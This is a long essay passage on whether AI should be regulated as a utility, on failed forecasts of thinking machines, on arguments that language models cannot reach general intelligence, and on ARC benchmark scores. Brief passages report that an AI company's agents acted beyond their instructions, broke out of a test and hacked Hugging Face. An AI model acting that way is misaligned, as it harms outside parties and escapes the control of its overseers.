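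State utility commissions already influence AI in another way, because data centres are very large customers of the power companies that the commissions oversee. *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* (Glosser, 2026) counts 27 states with pending legislation on how such customers should connect to the grid and what they should pay.

### How well AI fits

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute the economic basis of Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the previous two or three years. Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017, when its researchers invented the design behind modern language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Prices also fell. OpenAI's best public model cost $10 per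 million input tokens in early 2025, and by August its more capable successor cost an eighth as much.

They also compare the cost of training with the size of the market. They suggest that training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion and that answering users' questions costs OpenAI perhaps $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. By those figures, the market is still strictly a natural monopoly, because two companies that each trained such a model and split the customers would spend $7 billion, where one would spend $6 billion. But the extra $1 billion is only about 8% of the revenue, so the market can support several suppliers, whereas a country railway route with only enough traffic for one line could not support a second.

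The comparison leaves out research, however. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money, which they attribute mostly to spending on research and growth. If a company has to spend that money every year to stay among the leaders, the spending is also a fixed cost, and the industry is closer to the railways than it appears from their figures.

Their stronger argument is that companies can match the leaders' earlier models for much less money. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. If railway track had become cheaper at that rate, a line that cost $8 million would have cost a rival $1 million two years later. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model for just over $5 million in 2024, and it far outperformed GPT-4, on which OpenAI had spent more than $100 million. The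 DeepSeek figure excludes earlier research, but anyone who copies the method can skip that research too. The most advanced models, however, keep getting more expensive to train, so customers have many suppliers if last year's quality is enough but about four if they need the best.

Narechania and Sitaraman also expected concentration because a popular model collects more data from its users, which makes it better and attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib think this matters less now that developers have turned to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Good problems are then more useful than records of conversations. Narechania and Sitaraman published before this change and before DeepSeek's success, so their account of the model layer is now more out of date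 than their account of chips and cloud computing.

Unlike electric current, AI models are not interchangeable. Goldstein and Salib note that one may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and that some people find one less irritating to talk to. These differences leave room for several suppliers, which weakens the case for price regulation. They also make regulation harder, because a regulator who sets a price has to define what the customer gets for it. Experts disagree deeply about how AI will improve, so Goldstein and Salib argue that a regulator who fixed quality standards would have to guess. They would rather let many companies try different approaches and accept that most will fail.

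In their account, open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, trail the best models by about six months, so a company can charge monopoly prices only for what no free model can yet do. Narechania and Sitaraman had already objected that "open" covers many degrees of access, and that some licences forbid using a model to compete with its maker. An open model still needs chips and computing power, which the same few companies sell. In 2019 Amazon used the open-source database MongoDB as the basis for a competing service.

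The two sides are partly talking about different markets. Goldstein and Salib confine their argument to models and agree that chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated. That makes cloud computing the best candidate for utility rules. It is already a metered service that thousands of businesses need, and an equal-access rule would work there much as it did on the railways. Common carriage would add little for a model that anyone can download, because no company controls access to it. That also means no company can cut off a dangerous user.

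Some AI agents have acted beyond their instructions, a problem that the old rules on railway access and prices never had to deal with. OpenAI's agents did so when they broke into Hugging Face, and equal access at a fair price does nothing to prevent this. A duty to serve all customers could even make it harder for a company to turn away one it suspects of planning an attack. Utility law does allow exceptions to that duty, and regulators have long imposed safety rules on railways alongside price rules. Narechania and Sitaraman mention that the law could make cloud and model companies liable for what customers do, or require users to have a licence. But those measures restrict access, while common carriage is meant to widen it, so a regulator would have to decide which aim comes first.

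### Whether the utility view requires doubt about AGI

Neither claim depends on the capability argument. Altman runs a company whose stated aim is to build AGI, and he expects to sell it by metered use. Goldstein and Salib, who reject utility regulation, call AI a revolutionary technology. They describe a future in which the world economy is six times its present size and four companies have automated about 6% of it. Those companies compete so hard that each keeps only 1% of its revenue as profit. In that future, AI would be a cheap commodity and also far more powerful than anything available in 2026.

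Supporters of regulation often start from fear of what AI may become, and some propose laws that few people would want for an ordinary utility such as a water company. The *Jacobin* article opens with OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats. El-Sayed justified public control by saying that no other industry could "cause human demise to the level that AI is offering." He wanted safety enforcement as well as public shares, because owning half the stock would not help if something catastrophic happened. In September 2026 Sanders, who wrote the ownership plan, introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders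 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

People who doubt AGI need not support regulating AI as a utility. Milton Mueller holds that AI is only a collection of separate applications. If he is right, a utility commission would have no single service called "intelligence" to regulate.

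## Failed forecasts of thinking machines, 1957 to 2018

Scientists have been promising human-level machines since the 1950s, and the early deadlines all passed without one. Many people who doubt that AGI is near start from this record, asking why anyone should trust today's experts when those of 1957 were so confident and so wrong. The record bears mainly on the capability argument, because most early forecasts were about what machines would be able to do. Later forecasts about radiologists and driverless cars also bear on the diffusion argument.

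### Simon's deadlines

In November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told a meeting of operations researchers that some machines could already think, learn and create. He said that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints part of the published version, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell. It mentions a computer that designed small electric motors to customers' specifications and one at the University of Illinois that composed music in the style of Palestrina.

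Simon then predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion (unless the rules barred it), discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

None of the four had clearly come true by 1967. The best chess programs of 1968 played well below master level, according to the entry *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* in AGIRecord, an online list of AI forecasts. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, and AI systems did not find important theorems largely by themselves until the 2020s. Psychologists borrowed ideas from computing, but most of their theories never became programs. The prediction about music is too vague to score. Simon later called the predictions "a highly successful exercise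 in futurology" and said he would make them again, in an email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

Herbert Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. In the original passage, Simon used the principle of comparative advantage to argue that even if machines could do every job, firms would use them where their lead over people was largest, and people would keep the jobs where it was smallest. He expected those jobs to include driving earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. So he did not predict that people would run out of work, but decades after his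 deadline machines still could not do all the work that people can.

I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation".

The most notorious forecast of the period may have been made up. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser lists several plain errors in the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald". A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists found much less agreement than the famous quotations suggest. About 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

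### What Dreyfus saw in 1965

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the predictions with the results in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), two years before Simon's first deadline. In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner had beaten the chess program that Simon wrote with Newell and Cliff Shaw. An admirer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but historians credited the same proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting a usable system.

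Dreyfus thought these cases followed one pattern. Researchers had a dramatic success with an easy version of a task, announced that the rest would follow, and then ran into unexpected difficulties. They defined progress as movement toward the final goal, and Dreyfus wrote that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon.

Dreyfus also tried to explain the pattern. A good chess player first notices that something interesting is happening in one part of the board, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and only then works through the possible moves. He called this second step "counting out", and it was all that programs could do. The difficulty was worse outside games. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past races, but the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with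 the owner. A program could never finish checking every fact of this kind, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss one that mattered. People keep such facts at the edge of their attention and notice them when they become relevant.

Dreyfus then generalized from the programs of 1965 to all digital computers. He held that ordinary language, riddles and the recognition of distorted patterns were completely beyond them, and that they could handle chess and go only to a small extent. Further progress, he argued, would require "computers of an entirely different sort".

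In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh call Dreyfus's analysis astonishingly prescient for its time and correct for the right reasons, but say that he pushed it to extremes. His explanation of why the programs of the 1960s would stall has held up much better than his claims about what digital computers could never do. In 1967 Mac Hack, an MIT program, beat him at chess. Digital computers have since beaten the best human go players, and they translate ordinary language for millions of people every day.

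### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers. The council published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* points out that Lighthill named many people he had consulted but no specific papers.

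Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He objected to the work in between, on robots and general problem-solving programs, which he thought had achieved little. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s, and machines more intelligent than people by 2000. He replied that it would be wise to compare earlier predictions with what had happened, which is nearly the same argument from track record that skeptics make today. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, answered that the research Lighthill condemned had its own scientific aim, which was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour.

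Lighthill blamed the disappointments above all on what he called the combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Chess makes it easy to calculate. If a player has about b legal moves at each turn, a program that looks d turns ahead, counting both players' turns, must examine

N = b^d

positions. In a typical chess position b is about 30. The third column below gives the time a computer would need at a million positions a second, much faster than any chess program of 1972.

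| Turns ahead | Positions | Time for a full search | Time with ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| 8 | 656 billion | 8 days | 1.6 seconds |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years | 49 seconds |

A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn, so a computer a thousand times as fast can search only two turns further ahead, one for each player (30 × 30 = 900). Dr. Dobb's notes that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that a program would have to examine about 10^120 games to play perfectly, more than the number of atoms in the known universe.

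Lighthill was more worried about how programs would use knowledge than about chess. Suppose a program has to find three facts that together solve a problem. With 100 facts in memory, there are 161,700 possible groups of three. With 1,000 facts, there are about 166 million, roughly a thousand times as many. Teaching such a program more about the world could therefore make it slower to find an answer.

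The last column of the table shows how programmers got round much of the difficulty. Once a program finds one strong reply to a move, it can drop that move without checking the other replies. If it tries the best moves first, it needs only about 2 × b^(d/2) positions to reach the same decision. Programmers already knew this method in Lighthill's day, but it depends on good guesses about which moves to try first. Lighthill observed that people supplied all the judgement in the chess programs of 1972, and that nobody thought learning programs suitable for chess. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess. The explosion still defeats programs that have to search without good judgement, but AlphaZero learned which moves to focus on by playing against itself, and it became stronger than the best conventional program.

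Lighthill's own forecasts were fairly accurate up to 2000. He reported that most people who had studied the work considered it unrealistic to expect highly general systems in the twentieth century, and they were right. He said handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" of machines, but American banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques by the late 1990s. He refused to speculate beyond 2000, so his report gives little support to anyone who doubts that AGI will arrive in the 2030s.

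### The funding collapses

Governments had begun to lose patience before Lighthill wrote. In 1966 an advisory committee found that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that nobody was likely to soon. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation, according to a textbook history that Muehlhauser quotes. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks could not learn certain tasks, and funding for neural-network research soon fell to almost nothing. The Pentagon's research agency cut its AI funding around 1973. After Lighthill's report, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities, and the loss of confidence there lasted almost a decade.

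Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One of them configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned that inflated expectations would end in disaster. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and companies found that many expert systems were expensive to maintain.

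Muehlhauser found that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial products, although people often cite the two AI winters together as proof that AGI forecasts fail. A collection of published forecasts of human-level AI contains only three from 1971 to 1992. Hardly any experts predicted a date for AGI in those two decades, so the familiar joke that it has always been twenty years away is wrong about that period.

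Loss of funding is also poor evidence about which ideas will work. Neural networks lost nearly all their support around 1970, yet they are the basis of every language model in use today.

### Replies to the superintelligence warnings

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the fear of runaway AI to a wide audience, and Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk soon issued their own warnings. The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In 2015 he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. People had not yet landed there, he argued, so nobody could do useful work on the problem. The comparison holds only if the danger is distant and society will have time to respond as it gets closer. Both conditions depend on a forecast,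 so the comparison will not persuade someone who expects AGI in five years.

A year later, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel of 17 experts saw no reason to consider AI an imminent threat to humankind. The panel said that nobody had built machines with lasting goals and intentions of their own, and thought that nobody was likely to in the near future. That year Oren Etzioni, the head of an AI institute in Seattle, polled researchers to show that few of them shared Bostrom's worry. The AI100 panel was more confident about products and said that self-driving transport would soon be commonplace, but ten years later most American cities still have no driverless taxis. In that time, an AI company's agents have also broken out of a test and hacked another firm.

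*Apocalyptomania*, by the Notre Dame philosopher Howard, responded to a warning that Musk gave American governors in 2017. Howard called the record of technology forecasting "wretched" and cited a 1937 report for President Roosevelt that failed to foresee nuclear energy, antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers, although the science behind nearly all of them already existed. But the report missed breakthroughs that were close, so it gives as much reason to expect surprising breakthroughs as to doubt them.

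Howard also argued that companies would keep building a separate AI for each task because customers wanted that, and that nobody was trying to build a universal one, although DeepMind had been trying to do so since 2010. Within six years of Musk's speech, millions of people were using a single chatbot to translate letters, write programs and draft contracts.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then a Google engineer and later the designer of the ARC tests, disputed Good's idea of machines designing ever better machines. He argued that intelligence always fits a particular body and environment, so a mind cannot become more intelligent without limit while its environment stays the same. He added that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools. In his view, no single person could design a superhuman mind, and the system that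 improves itself is civilisation as a whole.

Chollet's strongest evidence came from science, which is already self-improving because discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but in his judgement progress has been roughly linear, because the easy discoveries come first and larger groups spend more effort on coordination. He expected self-improving AI to face the same obstacles.

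Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, replied to Chollet that human brains evolved for life on the savanna and still took people to the moon. He also pointed out that chimpanzees given the same books and tools would not build a civilisation, so differences between brains matter a lot. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. This is some evidence against Chollet, since friction has not so far cancelled the gain from AI's help, but a doubling is far short of an intelligence explosion.

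Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at Berkeley, was less interested in whether AGI was possible. His 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* begins with his wife's pregnancy fourteen years earlier. An ultrasound showed white spots around the baby's heart, and a specialist told the couple that these raised the risk of Down syndrome to one in 20. The definitive test carried a risk of about one in 300 of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the statistics came from a British study done ten years before the scan on a lower-resolution machine, and he concluded that the newer machine was probably picking up harmless noise. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter, but he believed that other parents were losing babies because of the same error.

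The hospitals in this story needed a way to track where data came from and whether it still applied, not a machine that thinks like a person. Jordan compared the situation to the centuries before civil engineering, when people put up buildings and bridges and some fell down. He wanted a comparable discipline for systems that combine data, computers and people. His essay supports the control argument's claim that AI safety is an engineering task, but it also implies that the engineering did not yet exist in 2018.

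### Brooks and his scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who led MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* in 2017. One of the sins is confusing performance with competence. A person who can label a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far someone can throw a frisbee and whether it is edible, but a program that produces the same label may be unable to answer either question.

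Another sin on Brooks's list is to assume that exponential growth will continue. iPod storage at a given price doubled nearly every year until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given a 2017 model about 160,000 gigabytes, but customers had all the space they needed for music, and the best iPhone of 2017 had 256 gigabytes. The last sin on the list is overestimating how fast people put new technology to use, which is the diffusion argument in brief.

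On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that the predictions held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. Half a year later, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored seven more early, which left 19 open.

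| Event | Brooks's date | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with free choice of stops | 2032 or later | Waymo had a similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 or later | Waymo was aiming for 10 cities by the end of the year |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models |
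| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | 2028 or later | No solid demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | 2048 or later | Open |

Brooks deserves credit for putting dates on his predictions and returning to them, which few forecasters do. But a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 also comes true if it never happens, so a pessimist can score well without much skill. Brooks also does the scoring himself, and he counted his prediction about a successor to deep learning as correct. Yet he explains in the scorecard that language models run on the same kind of neural network, only with many more layers, so by a stricter reading deep learning has not yet had a successor.

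### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. According to a 2025 article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*, American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015.

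In 2017 a Stanford group that included Ng reported a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the radiologists in the group's test, and by 2025 American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. But according to Mousa, radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, and much of the rest talking to doctors and patients or supervising scans. Cheaper and faster scans can also lead doctors to order more of them. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast went wrong mostly because of the gap between what a model can do in a test and what a hospital needs from a doctor, which is consistent with the diffusion argument.

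Industry leaders' forecasts about self-driving cars were even less accurate. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 that they had made by 2017. Eighteen of the predicted events were due by 2025, and he reports that none has happened, even late.

Passengers in San Francisco can nevertheless summon a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat, eight years before the date Brooks gave. One estimate put Waymo's fleet at about 1,800 cars in five American cities in August 2025, and the company planned to add five more cities during 2026. Brooks considers the service a partial success at most, because control-centre staff give the cars guidance in situations they can't handle and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open.

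A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much the cars depend on this help. They came to more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent staff so many requests to confirm it was safe to go that some cars blocked junctions while they waited. Brooks reports that Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and that its cars helped to cause an hours-long traffic jam on 4 July. He is right that the companies have not delivered what they promised in 2017. But for an Uber driver who loses fares to Waymo, it matters little whether staff occasionally advise the car.

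### What a bad record implies

Suppose that experts announce AGI within twenty years whether or not it is close. Their announcement then carries no information. The rule for updating a belief on new evidence makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × P(forecast, if AGI is near) / P(forecast, if AGI is not near)

If experts are equally likely to forecast that AGI is near whether or not it is, someone who saw a 10% chance that AGI is near before hearing them should still see a 10% chance. If experts are twice as likely to make the forecast when AGI really is near, odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, or about 18%. A poor record is a reason to think the two likelihoods are closer to equal, but it can't lower the estimate below 10%, because an uninformative forecast isn't evidence that AGI is far off.

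The long absence of AGI is separate evidence against an early arrival. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After n years without the event, the chance that it happens within the next m years is m / (n + m + 1). Researchers have been trying since about 1956, so n is 70, and the chance for the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. This estimate uses only the number of years and leaves out everything else about AI, including the huge growth in money and computing power. Even after seventy years of failure, the estimate is high enough that most people would take a similar risk to their house seriously.

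Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because they were too vague to score. Levermore (2023) compared more recent expert forecasts, from 2016, with the results so far and judged that AI had advanced faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

Sceptics need to pass the same test. One commenter on the post by Armstrong and his co-authors compared Dreyfus to a program that is meant to sort people into two groups but always answers "A". If three-quarters of the people belong to group A, it scores 75% without learning anything. Someone who says every year that AGI will not arrive that year will be right every year except one, and will give no warning of the exception. Another commenter replied that Dreyfus deserved more credit because he had given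 reasons that others could check.

Some of those reasons no longer hold. In 1961 Shannon said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine whose components worked together in large groups, with no single component having a simple task. In 1965 Dreyfus quoted the remark to describe what digital computers lacked. Neural networks work roughly this way, and they run on digital computers. Brooks's doubts about robots have held up better. He wrote in 2018 that the robot hands in wide use had not improved in forty years, and in 2026 he still saw only slow progress on hands with fingers.

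## Arguments that language models cannot reach general intelligence, 2019 to 2025

Dreyfus criticised programs whose rules people had written by hand. Language models learn from examples instead, and between 2019 and 2025 a new group of critics gave other reasons to doubt that such models could become AGI. These reasons all belong to the capability argument. They have little bearing on how fast people will adopt AI, and a system well short of AGI could still be hard to control. Some critics also named things that language models would not be able to do, and models have since done several of them.

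### Text without meaning

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. It manages small talk, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because nothing in the messages had connected the words "bear" and "stick" with real bears and sticks, and they thought a language model was in the same position.

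Bender and Koller also gave a simpler test, which was to finish the sentence "Three plus five equals". GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, could not do this correctly, and they argued that no pure language model could. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, the same year as their paper, added two-digit numbers correctly every time in OpenAI's test when given a few worked examples. Chatbots now also give sensible advice about bear attacks, the subject of the paper's other test.

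Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave the argument its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They described a language model as joining words according to how often they appear together, without reference to their meaning. Most of the paper is about practical dangers, such as the energy used in training, the prejudices models absorb from the web, and readers assuming that somebody meant what a fluent text says. The paper urged researchers to document their data carefully and look beyond ever larger models. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg objected in *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"* (2021) that most of these dangers had little to do with a model's size.

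Whether the parrot comparison can be tested depends on what "understanding" means. If it requires contact with the physical world, a model trained only on text lacks it by definition, however well it performs. If it means having an internal picture of a situation and using it to get new cases right, researchers can look for that picture. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network on written records of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

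Othello is a small, orderly world, so the experiment doesn't prove that a chatbot has an accurate picture of economics or of someone's kitchen. But it refutes the general claim that predicting sequences can never produce more than word statistics. The parrot comparison also fits badly with AI's recent proofs of previously unproved theorems. The parrot paper's warning about fluent text has held up much better. Lawyers have filed briefs citing many invented cases because a chatbot's citations looked real.

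### Libraries, markets and language models

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, called the discussion of models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They put language models in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. The price of wheat, for example, sums up what thousands of farmers and bakers know about harvests and demand, although none of them knows it all. Similarly, a language model sums up what millions of people have written.

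Two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, developed the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". They say AI may be very important, but not in the ways inherited myths suggest. Their view is close to the normal technology view, and it doesn't depend on models being weak.

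Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and language models to solve problems without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, they could pick a ruler, which people associate with drawing, or a teapot, which has a round base. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time. GPT-4, the best of the models, did so about three-quarters of the time, and some older models did far worse. The researchers concluded that models are good at imitating but bad at innovating. However, the gap between GPT-4 and the children was fairly small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

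Most educated adults, like language models, get their knowledge from other people's writing, and they are still agents. Developers can also turn a model into an agent, and no library or price has ever done anything like what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. Farrell and Shalizi can reply that companies built those agents and set them to work. That is true and matters for deciding who is responsible, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to stop an agent.

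In an August 2025 post excerpted in *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025), Farrell wrote that models had improved, but that even Sam Altman had begun "soft-pedaling the AGI talk". A chief executive's choice of words is weak evidence about what a technology can do. The account of language models as cultural technologies made no dated prediction, so no test score can refute it.

### Errors that accumulate

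Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the way language models produce text would doom them. They are autoregressive, which means that each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off every path that leads to a correct one. If these errors are independent of one another and nothing can undo them, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

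P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes the slides in which LeCun presented the formula. He accepted that better training could reduce the error rate e but not that it could remove the problem, and he wanted models that did not work token by token. He was pessimistic because halving the error rate only doubles the length of text that a model can manage, as the second and third columns below show.

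| Length in tokens | e = 0.1% | e = 0.05% | e = 0.1%, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 61% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 98% |

The last column drops the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose that once a model has gone wrong, it has a chance r of noticing and repairing the mistake at each later token. In the long run, its chance of being on track at any moment settles at

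r / (e + r)

If e is 0.1% and r is 5%, the result is 0.05 / 0.051, or 98%, however long the answer is. A model that rarely notices its mistakes loses most of this benefit, so the argument depends on how large r is in practice.

LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that the independence of errors was a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). Fridman asked whether a model might instead drift back toward the truth. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether the formula describes real systems that check their work, as coding agents do when they run a program's tests.

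People who accepted LeCun's argument thought it would be impractical to teach models to recover from their mistakes, because it would require a collection of model mistakes and human-written corrections many times larger than the internet. Reinforcement learning made such a collection unnecessary by rewarding models for recovering from their own mistakes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way had begun to stop in the middle of a solution and recheck earlier steps.

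Something like the decay LeCun described does appear in long tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the software tasks they complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's results roughly fitted a constant risk of failure per minute of work, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete only a quarter of two-hour tasks. But METR also found that the length of task agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster reports that a mid-January 2026 prediction of this measure already looked clearly too low by early March. LeCun's formula is thus a fair description of how one model's success falls with task length, but the growth in the length agents can handle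 counts against his claim that the problem can't be fixed without abandoning autoregressive models.

### Chollet's tests of unfamiliar problems

François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system that skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places.

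He based his test, ARC, on that definition. Each problem shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow. Each problem has a different rule, so memorising old answers helps little. The rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and most people find the problems fairly easy.

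For years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, the product of a far larger effort, scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had built o3 by turning a language model into a reasoning model, also called a "thinking" model. In remarks that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and said that all intuition about AI capabilities would have to change.

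Chollet and his colleagues released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. GPT-4.5, one of the largest models of the time, scored 0%, and o3 scored at most 3%. One sceptic, in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3 on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, took the result as proof that o3 was not AGI and proposed using the test and its planned successor to check future claims of AGI. The winner of that year's public competition scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' technical report, judged that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by what their training data covered.

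ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with hundreds of small turn-based games. Players get no instructions, rules or stated goal, and must work these out by trial and error. The organisers reported that people scored 100% and leading AI scored 0.26%. Soon afterwards, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, they reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The scores below come mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the standard-setup figures for November come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

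| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
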